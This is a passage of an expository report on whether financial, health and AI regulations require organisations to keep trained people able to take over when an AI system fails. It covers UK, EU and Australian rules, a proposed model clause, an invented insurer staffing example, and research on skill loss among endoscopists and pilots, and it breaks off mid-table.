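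Critical third parties must follow operational resilience rules for their systemic services and submit a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The regime also encourages them to share information with the firms they serve, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. A bank might therefore hear sooner about a fault in a model. These measures make a supplier less likely to fail, but they do not help a bank whose supplier fails anyway, or one that has to stop using AI for an unrelated reason. Firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

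### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' information and communication technology. Shelby points out that this includes any AI system that supports a financial service.

Under Article 11, a firm needs a continuity policy and plans for response and recovery, based on a business impact analysis. It must test the plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to the systems behind its critical or important functions. The European Commission's technical standards list scenarios the plans must consider, including a supplier's insolvency, political instability in the supplier's country, the absence of key staff, and a critical function whose quality falls to an unacceptable level. The Anthropic withdrawal resembles the political instability scenario, and silent degradation resembles the loss of quality.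 When a firm tests a switch to its backup facilities, it must also check that critical functions can run on them for a sufficient period. ISO 22301 has no equivalent requirement, but this one is about backup technology.

Article 28(8) requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must consider that the supplier could fail or its service could get worse. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. For an AI model, moving in-house could mean running a freely available model on its own servers. The firm also needs contingency measures to keep its business going in the meantime, but these don't have to involve people.

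EU authorities have designated 19 critical suppliers. HSF Kramer dates the first designations to 2025, before the UK had any. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. As in the UK, the suppliers named are cloud, data, telecoms and IT companies, and none is an AI developer.

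### Australia's standard and APRA's letter

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. Its operational risk standard, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025. It requires firms to identify their critical operations and set three tolerance levels for each: the longest disruption they would accept, the most data they could lose, and the minimum level of service they would maintain under alternative arrangements. Firms must also have a credible continuity plan and exercise it every year. CPS 230 is a good basis for a fallback requirement because the minimum service level makes firms specify how much of the service they would maintain without their normal systems.

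APRA (2026) applied its standards to AI in a letter to all regulated firms in April. In late 2025 it had examined several large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, all of which were adopting AI. Many firms were testing or introducing it in insurance claims, loan applications, fraud detection and dealings with customers. The letter's requirement for fallbacks is the most directly worded in the financial rules and guidance described here: "Where AI supports critical operations, credible fallback processes are required".

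APRA does not define "credible" or "fallback", or say whether people have to operate the process. The sentence appears in a list of expectations about information security, next to software patching and penetration testing, so readers might expect a technical fallback. The word "processes" could suggest work done by staff, but it also covers an automatic switch to another model.

APRA found that few of the firms had shown robust contingency planning or had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. Some relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Developers also build AI into other software, so firms could not always tell which models or suppliers they ultimately depended on. APRA also found weak controls over how firms decommission AI. It gives no figures, so "few" could mean one firm in twenty or one in four. These were large firms with plenty of money for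 testing, so smaller firms may not have tested more, although APRA suggests that some are at an earlier stage of adoption and may therefore have less to replace.

The letter is guidance and does not change the law, but an Australian bank would now find it hard to admit to its supervisor that it had never considered a fallback for AI. APRA threatens stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

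### Guidance in the United States

US regulators rely more on guidance. In 2020, the federal banking agencies published sound practices for operational resilience. These were addressed to the largest banks and created no new requirements. Examiners also use a 2019 handbook on business continuity management from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates the agencies.

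Some other sectors have binding rules with a narrower purpose. The security rule of the health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to be able to continue, during an emergency, the processes that protect electronic patient data. A hospital could meet this requirement even if it could not read any scans. Electricity companies follow reliability standards on responding to cyber incidents and recovering their systems.

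### The EU AI Act requires a way to stop

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors, so it could affect a hospital as well as a bank. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The fraud model in the example would probably not count, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can bring them to a safe halt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires an organisation using such a system to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

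Neither provision requires a fallback for the system. If S:t Göran came to suspect that its screening software was missing cancers, it might have to suspend the software, but the AI Act would not require it to have a second radiologist available. The lack of a fallback could also make the duty to stop less effective. The hospital itself decides whether there is reason to suspect a risk, and managers who know that a suspension would halt screening have a strong motive to conclude that there isn't.

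Article 15(4) comes closer to requiring a fallback. It requires high-risk systems to be robust. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Perez points out that both steps are optional. They are also properties of the product, so a provider could satisfy the article with a spare copy of the same model.

Article 26(2) requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement does more to preserve human skill than any other part of the Act, but overseeing a system takes different skills from doing its work. A loan officer might learn to notice when a credit model behaves oddly without being able to assess 200 applications a week unaided.

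The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. Shelby notes that formal adoption was still pending in July. Banks' duties to keep services running therefore took effect well before most of the duties to be able to stop the AI.

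### Do any of these rules require people?

Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to sustain essential services when an AI system is interrupted. The duty would cover only a minimum level of service, defined by sector rules, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. According to Perez, neither continuity law nor the AI instruments currently impose such a duty or require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. The continuity texts Perez cites for this are all American: the HIPAA rule, two electricity standards and the banking handbook.

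The broader part of the claim is not true of finance elsewhere. A UK bank must stay within its impact tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If losing an AI model is one of those scenarios, the bank has a duty to sustain the service through an AI-related interruption. An Australian bank has to state a minimum level of service, much as Perez proposes. But the narrower claim, that no text requires the capacity to work without AI, is true of all these rules. An organisation could comply with any of them without having anyone able to do the work.

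| Rules | Closest duty to a fallback | How an organisation could comply without people |
|---|---|---|
| UK resilience rules | Stay within the impact tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios | Switch to a second AI supplier in time |
| DORA | Test continuity plans every year and have a tested exit from suppliers | Move to another model on its own servers |
| CPS 230 and APRA's letter | Maintain a minimum service level, with "credible fallback processes" | Run an older model at reduced capacity |
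| HIPAA security rule | Continue the processes that protect patient data | Restore the data systems from a backup |
| EU AI Act | Be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and suspend it if it may present a risk | Suspend the service along with the system |

American proposals have the same gap. Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, under which the government would consider requiring companies to move an operation "to a backup system or an earlier version". A company could meet that requirement by switching to an earlier version of the same AI.

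As with ISO 22301, whether people are needed depends on the scenario. If a bank tests the loss of every AI model that could do the job, it has to use analysts, fixed rules or both. Analysts who make decisions with the help of fixed rules would be a human-operable fallback. UK supervisors could press a bank to test this scenario, but SS1/21 does not require it.

Losing the use of AI is a severe but plausible disruption for a bank, even when everything else works normally. The bank might discover, for example, that every model it has tried wrongly blocks payments from one ethnic group, and have to stop using AI for screening. Managers could object that AI is becoming infrastructure like power, transport or telecommunications. The PRA does not expect firms to withstand everything, and accepts that some could not stay within their tolerances without those services. But the comparison is weak,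 because a power cut also stops a bank's competitors and customers, whereas a bank can lose the use of AI on its own.

Perez's claim is strongest outside finance. S:t Göran has no financial supervisor and no impact tolerance. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many hospitals to plan for business continuity, but the examples it gives are backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. A hospital that restored its image archive within an hour could comply and still have only one reader for each mammogram.

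### The dispute over AI-specific rules

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise UK financial policy, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury has since designated the main cloud companies, but as of mid-November it had not designated any stand-alone AI developer.

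The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the accusation on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden (2026) defends rules that set outcomes without naming a technology, and notes that the industry has welcomed this approach. According to Shelby, the FCA also argues that AI changes within months, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to prescribe how a model should work, but a weaker objection to requiring firms to be able to work without one, since that requirement would not have to change with each new model.

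Industry approval is weak evidence that firms have working fallbacks, because firms have good reason to like rules that let them choose their own scenarios. APRA's findings are more informative. Its standards are also technology-neutral, and few of the firms it examined had tested an exit from a critical AI provider. APRA criticised a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology" as well. But CPS 230 had been in force for only a few months when APRA did its review, so the firms may have needed more time. APRA kept the neutral standards and explained in a letter what they mean for AI. UK regulators could do the same without writing a new rule.

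The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Breeden agrees that stress tests are valuable and says the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests. The Bank is also keeping its technology-neutral approach under review, including whether AI needs "further action or guardrails". Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, saw no evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened it, but expected the risks to grow, possibly fast.

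Neither side was mainly concerned with whether people could take the work back from AI. The Treasury Committee wanted stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", such as a sudden fall in share prices. A bank could survive such a shock and still be unable to screen payments by hand. Much of the Bank of England's scenario analysis is also about markets and the economy. An industry taskforce that it supports has published two severe but plausible AI scenarios for firms to test against, though both are about attackers using AI.

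Later statements have covered similar subjects. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. According to Shelby, it reinforces existing expectations, including those on overseeing suppliers and recovering from AI-enabled attacks. When the first critical third parties came under supervision in July, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that a single failure "can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms use the same providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has made sound practices for adopting AI a priority for 2026. Its work could influence regulators in many countries, and would be a natural place to specify whether a fallback for AI has to include people.

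## Writing a requirement that a real fallback would meet and an empty one would fail

None of the financial rules requires a firm to have people who can do the AI's work. A regulator, a standards committee or a company's own board could add that duty in a page of text. The wording is hard to get right because a firm with no usable fallback can still produce almost any document the rule requires.

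### Four tiers of dependency

Shelby's method for financial firms is the closest thing to a draft of such a requirement. A firm lists every AI component behind each important service, including AI inside software it has bought. It then rates each component's criticality, meaning how badly the service would suffer without it, and classes the dependency as substitutable, degradable or irreducible.

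The ratings combine into four tiers. Tier 1 is for critical components that are irreducible, meaning they have no fallback. Shelby wants the board to know about each of these, and the firm to plan its exit and redesign the service until the component belongs in Tier 2. Tier 2 is for critical components that the firm can replace or do without. For these, the firm sets a tolerance for running without the AI and regularly rehearses the switch. Tier 3 is for less critical components with no fallback, which the firm should contain because staff may gradually come to rely on them for something critical. Tier 4 needs only ordinary monitoring.

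In one of Shelby's examples, a single outside model runs a firm's customer service assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of documents from new customers. Each use may look minor, but the firm would lose them all at once if the model became unavailable, so Shelby recommends assessing the supplier as a whole. The example also suggests that a firm could count its fallback staff twice, for instance by relying on the same 20 people to take over both customer service and document analysis.

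Shelby applies tolerances to correctness as well as downtime. The firm decides in advance "how bad is too bad", checks the model against test cases, watches for changes in the data it receives, and starts the fallback when accuracy drops below the limit. Shelby also holds that a fallback "documented but not resourced" is not a control, so a component belongs in Tier 1 if nobody can operate its manual path, however the firm has classified it in its register.

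Shelby illustrates the proposed method with stylised examples and reports no trial of it in a real firm. The method also falls short on reversibility, because Tier 2 treats a second AI supplier and a staffed claims team as equally good.

Shelby suggests that later work could turn substitutability into a numerical score, but with a weighted score, a firm can make up for a missing fallback with good marks elsewhere. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from Santander's AI research lab, scores a job before a bank automates it and recommends keeping the human role if the resilience risk reaches 0.70 out of 1. Whether a manual fallback exists is one part of that score, and an example loan-approval job without one scores 0.61, so it passes. A separate check on regulatory exposure catches a similar job in the UK, but it only leads to a person supervising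 the AI. A requirement should therefore make every element pass or fail on its own.

### A model clause

The clause below combines Shelby's approach with Perez's proposed duty to sustain a minimum service. It uses the scenario the existing rules leave out, in which no AI is available for the task. It would belong in clause 8 of ISO 22301, with the other duties on continuity solutions. A financial regulator could issue it as guidance on rules it already has.

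1. The organisation shall apply this clause to every service that relies on AI and whose loss would cause unacceptable harm. This includes AI inside products it buys.
2. For each service, it shall state the minimum volume, highest error rate and longest wait that people will maintain when no AI is available for the task.
3. It shall state how soon after the loss of the AI people will reach that level.
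4. It shall be able to hold that level for as long as it would need to recruit and train permanent staff, and for at least 30 days.
5. It shall keep a list of named people, enough for every shift, who have each passed a test of the work without AI in the past 12 months. It shall not count anyone towards two services that could lose their AI together.
6. Those people shall be able to reach the records, forms and software they need while the AI and everything its supplier runs are off.
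7. Whenever the service is running, a named person on duty shall have the authority to suspend the AI without asking anyone. A named person shall decide when it may return.
8. People shall check a random sample of the AI's output, and the organisation shall start the fallback when errors pass a limit it has set in advance.
9. Only the board may exempt a service, for at most 12 months at a time. It shall record its reasons and approve a tested way of suspending the service safely.

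The periods of 30 days and 12 months are starting points, which a water company and a bank might adjust differently.

### An insurer that would fail

In this invented example, an insurer's AI triages 6,000 claims a day, of which 1,500 are urgent, such as a claim from a family that has had to leave a flooded home. The insurer's continuity plan says claims staff will triage by hand if the AI fails. An auditor who read the plan and saw the claims staff at their desks might be satisfied.

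Without the AI, a handler can decide 30 urgent claims a day, so the insurer would need 50 handlers on duty to decide the 1,500 that arrive each day. It has kept 20, who can decide 600 a day. The backlog of urgent claims therefore grows by 900 a day and reaches the insurer's tolerance of 4,500 after five days. After 19 days, the length of Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, the backlog is 17,100. Another 85,500 claims that were not urgent on arrival are waiting, and some will have become urgent as small leaks got bigger.

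Item 4 of the clause, on how long the fallback must last, determines how many people the insurer needs. With 35 handlers, it would reach its tolerance after ten days. With 43, it would get through 19 days with 3,990 claims waiting. If recruiting and training a new handler takes 12 weeks, the insurer needs 49 to last that long. Most of the extra people are needed to get from five days to 19, and lasting longer takes relatively few more. Training time is a better basis for the period than a guess about the length of an outage. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that staff ability has to last until extra training or help takes effect.

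The June withdrawal also shows why the clause covers how soon people can start. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time (10:21 pm in London), and the company had to disable the models abruptly. It was a Friday, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order took effect immediately. If an organisation's plan began with a meeting on Monday morning, more than two days of claims would already have piled up.

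The arithmetic so far assumes that the handlers know which 1,500 claims are urgent, but sorting them was the AI's job. If a person needs one minute to sort a claim, sorting 6,000 claims takes 100 hours, a full day's work for more than 13 people, before anyone starts deciding claims. The insurer could avoid most of this work if its claim form asked whether anyone is hurt and whether the home is safe to live in, because ordinary software could then put the urgent claims at the top of the list. Under item 6, on records and tools, the insurer should discover the sorting problem before it loses the AI.

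The authority to stop an AI system is easy to write down, but organisations often seem to lack it. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it and the harm was informational or economic, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority. Misdirected insurance claims are that sort of harm. But authority is little use to a duty manager with only 20 handlers, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, stopping an AI gets harder when there is no workable alternative. The duty manager also needs a procedure for half-finished work, since payments the AI has already ordered may go out after someone switches it off.

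For silent degradation, suppose the AI marks about 4,500 claims a day as non-urgent and is normally wrong about 0.5% of them. Handlers re-read 200 of these claims each day, which takes one person less than half a day, and usually find about one that is urgent. The insurer switches to the fallback if they find five or more in a day. While the AI works normally, chance alone would trigger the fallback about once in nine months. If the error rate rose to 3%, the AI would send 135 urgent claims a day to the slow queue. The handlers would then have about a 70% chance of reaching the limit on the first day, and over 90% by the end of the second. Shelby warns that monitoring is harder when a firm reaches a model through a supplier's interface. Re-reading a sample partly solves this, because the handlers need only the claims and the AI's answers. Managers could still set the limit too high for the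 AI ever to reach, so an auditor should ask how they chose it.

### Why not use a second model?

The insurer's finance director would probably ask why the company can't just sign a contract with a second AI supplier. If one supplier has an outage, a second model is the better fallback. It could take over in minutes and handle all 6,000 claims, whereas 50 handlers would keep up only with the urgent ones. It would also cost little while idle, and might well be more accurate than people working through a backlog. A second model would have been enough in June, when many customers could have switched to another Anthropic model without changing supplier.

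Two suppliers can also fail together if they share infrastructure. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, whose network supports about 20% of the world's websites, affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The outage lasted about five and a half hours. The risk of another like it is a reason for the insurer to run the backup model on its own computers, but a poor reason to keep 50 handlers, because the insurer could wait that long.

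A government order wider than the one in June would be more serious. If it covered every American model, the insurer would need a model made outside the United States. If it banned the use of AI to decide claims, the insurer could not lawfully use any model for that, even one running on its own computers.

Different models can also share a flaw. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies, so an insurer that buys the two best models on the market is more likely to get two that share errors. The researchers also simulated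 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers' choices had been independent.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend heavily on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one compares. Some wrong answers are plausible enough that models with little else in common choose them. This matters more for explaining why models agree than it does for the insurer, because a customer whose urgent claim both models overlook has the same problem whatever the reason. But multiple-choice questions are very different from insurance claims, so the insurer should run both models on its own old claims and count the mistakes they share.

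It could also choose a backup that works differently from its main model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models produce their answers and put together varied groups of five. Deciding by majority vote, the varied groups gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability, so most of the errors remained. They also argue that the number of suppliers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. Handlers share blind spots too, especially after years of approving the AI's suggestions, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model.

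If the insurer decides to stop using AI for triage, a second model won't help. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what may remain after an organisation removes an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost know-how, and less confidence in human decisions. Managers often assume that the old abilities will return naturally once the system is gone.

An older rules engine would keep working after more of these losses than a second model would. The insurer can run it on its own computers and see exactly why it marked a claim as urgent. But someone has to update the rules as products change, and people have to handle the cases the rules can't settle. In the earlier bank example, going back to fixed rules gave the analysts five times as many payments to check.

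| What the insurer loses | Second AI supplier | Older rules engine | Trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, through an outage | Works at full volume, unless both share infrastructure | Works, with more errors | Work at the minimum level |
| Particular models, through a government order | Works if the order does not cover it | Works | Work |
| Trust in its model, through a flaw that other models share | Unreliable | Probably works, as its errors differ | Probably work, unless they have picked up the AI's habits |
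| All AI for the task, through a ban or its own decision | Does not work | Works if the law or decision allows it and people handle the exceptions | Work |

A second model is therefore enough for a service that the organisation could suspend without serious harm if it had to give up AI altogether, such as an internal tool that summarises meetings. For urgent claims, the insurer should have a second model that it can switch to within minutes of an outage, and human handlers who can take over if no model is available. The clause allows this, but the second model does not count as the human fallback.

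### When to suspend the service

People have never done some of the work that AI now does. For example, nobody can examine card payments one by one in the fraction of a second that a shop's card reader allows. A bank could still set fixed limits in advance, so that small payments go through and large ones, which could do the most damage, wait for a person to check them. Perez proposes a similar delay for certain actions by AI agents, such as holding a transfer before it becomes final so that an authorised person can step in. If even fixed limits and human checks on large payments are impossible, the board would have to use the exemption in item 9.

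A fallback can also do more harm than a pause. S:t Göran might find that radiologists doing second readings late at night, after a full shift, miss more cancers than a two-week postponement of screening would delay detecting. The hospital could estimate both harms in advance from its own test results. The answer would depend on the length of the pause, since a two-week delay is much less harmful than a year's.

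Stopping can be dangerous too, and a human fallback can be too small for the emergency in which it is most needed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request human confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. More than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

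Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. That suspension was safe, but it would probably have helped more if it had come earlier. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks regulators should now demand "some sort of proof" that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

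An organisation should have to suspend the service when people cannot meet the minimum level and waiting would do less harm than their mistakes. It should have to show that both conditions hold and that it can stop safely. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt in a "safe state", but Perez points out that the Act never defines one. For the insurer, a safe state might mean that no payment is half-finished, every waiting customer knows about the delay, and anyone in danger can reach a person by telephone.

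Hospital emergency triage would not qualify, because patients can die while they wait. A hospital that cannot keep enough people to do triage without AI should not hand it over to AI, and its board should not be able to approve an exemption.

### Small firms

An insurer with a hundredth of the volume would receive 15 urgent claims a day, which is half a day's work for one handler. But handlers take holidays and fall ill, so the insurer would need at least two trained people. In proportion to its claims, that is four times as many as the large insurer needs.

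Small firms could share a reserve of trained staff, much as S:t Göran might borrow readers from another hospital. This works if one firm has a problem with its own system. But firms that use the same supplier may all need the reserve on the same day, so it has to be large enough to cover them all at once.

A lighter version of the clause might require a small firm to have only a minimum service level, someone with the authority to switch the AI off, and a safe way to suspend the service. Eligibility should depend on how much harm the firm's customers would suffer if the service stopped, as well as on how many people it employs, because the patients of a tiny village clinic may have nowhere else to go.

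### What the staff cost

Suppose each handler costs the invented insurer £50,000 a year and works 225 days. Increasing the number on duty from 20 to 49, every day of the year, would take about 47 more employees and cost £2.35 million, or just over £1 for each of the 2.19 million claims a year. That is the cost if the extra staff do nothing else useful. The insurer could instead train people in its complaints and underwriting departments and have them decide claims for a few days each month. It would then lose their usual work on those days and during an outage.

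Practice might cost more than salaries. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) estimates the share of cases that people must work on themselves to stay good enough to catch the AI's mistakes. The formula is h = γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, γ reflects how fast unused skill fades, and φ reflects how fast people learn from the AI's failures. If AI fails in 10% of radiology cases, as Bauer assumes, people must work on 92% of cases themselves. In software development, with a failure rate of 30%, the share is 75%. The more reliable the AI is, the more work people must do themselves, because they see fewer failures to learn from. For resilience, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume the opposite trend, in which the risk falls a little every year as AI becomes more reliable.

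Bauer's result that people must do 92% of the work assumes that they learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist can also learn from a scan that the AI reads correctly, by reading it first and later finding out whether the woman had cancer. The true share is therefore probably much lower than 92%, a level that would leave little point in using the AI. An organisation could also concentrate the practice in one team. Bauer's percentages come from a calibrated model, so they are a poor basis for a staffing budget, and tests of unaided skill would be a better one.

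These costs appear in the accounts every year, but *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm may discover the value of its people only when something breaks. One remedy is to estimate, before automating a job, what it would cost to return it to people. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include the cost of reintroducing human oversight in their score, but they cap it at €500,000. A job that would cost €5 million to restore therefore adds no more to the score than one that would cost €500,000.

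Liability insurance might pay for part of the fallback. A professional firm can promise to compensate clients if it fails to catch the AI's errors, and this promise costs less for a firm with capable staff because it expects to pay out less often. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models what happens when an underwriter backs the promise. In the model, the backing widens the range of contracts in which clients can use the promise to tell capable firms from those that only claim to be capable, but only if the underwriter inspects training logs, drills and staffing rosters. If underwriters don't inspect and also charge a whole profession the same rate, capable firms end up subsidising the others.

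This idea is theoretical, and Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, has some interest in more inspections. It is still promising, because a lower premium would reward a firm for its trained staff even in years when the AI never fails. The underwriter would have to check that the staff can do the work without the AI.

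## Keeping staff able to do the work, and measuring it

A fallback team needs people who can still do the work when the AI stops working. How often they must practise and how many of them an organisation needs depend on how fast their skills fade once AI handles the routine cases. Researchers have measured this in only a few fields, mainly colonoscopy and flying, and their results are mixed.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

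In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval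 for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

It is less clear that the AI caused this. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thinks the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. That difference could be chance,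 or it could reflect a change in the patients or the workload. In a reply to critics, Budzyń's team describes the study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle them.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations in which the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final result differed significantly from its first.

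The trial could have missed a modest loss. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, staff would perform worst just after an AI system failed and would improve as they got used to working without it. That initial drop would matter a lot to an organisation whose continuity plan assumes full performance from the start of an outage, but little to one giving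 up AI permanently.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in a three-year study of 4,712 matched patients at one Japanese centre. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI. However, the study was not randomised, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI, and suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In Poland, by contrast, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, though these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference. The overall detection rate therefore doesn't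 reliably show whether doctors are getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. In all three colonoscopy studies, the doctors still did the whole examination themselves while the AI also looked for abnormalities. The studies are therefore a poor guide to what happens when AI takes over a task completely.

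### Pilots and the skills they stop using

Aviation offers better evidence on complete handovers, because a modern airliner navigates by itself for most of a flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the automation off.

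The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When the researchers took away the computer that follows the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a serious error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. None of the pilots ever practised navigating this way.

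The researchers also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings without telling the pilots, then gave them false instrument readings. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed throughout the cockpit, 15 nearly stalled. Pilots who said they practised such faults in training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

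Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. But the pattern fits a 1971 experiment they describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but got significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Most office work that AI takes over, such as assessing a loan or checking a contract, depends on the kind of skill that faded.

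Hand-eye skill does not last indefinitely either. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of long routes, since both reduce practice. The results are still a good reason not to accept years of experience as proof of competence, although ISO 22301 allows it.

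People are also poor judges of their own decline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. If a questionnaire asked claims handlers whether they could still work without AI, they would probably overestimate their ability too.

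### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Even an organisation that knows its staff are losing skill may have good financial reasons to let it happen. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, an AI safety researcher, model this decision in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, staff and an automated checker look for errors together. The staff lose skill without practice and training, which cost money. The checker sometimes stops working, leaving the staff to find errors alone.

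Evidence from staff adds to evidence from the checker, but with diminishing returns. If the two together already catch 99.3% of errors, even perfect staff could prevent only the remaining 0.7%, so the organisation gains little from improving their skill while the checker works. A better checker therefore justifies less spending on practice, which leaves staff less able to do the work when the checker fails.

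Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. The figures below come from the simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
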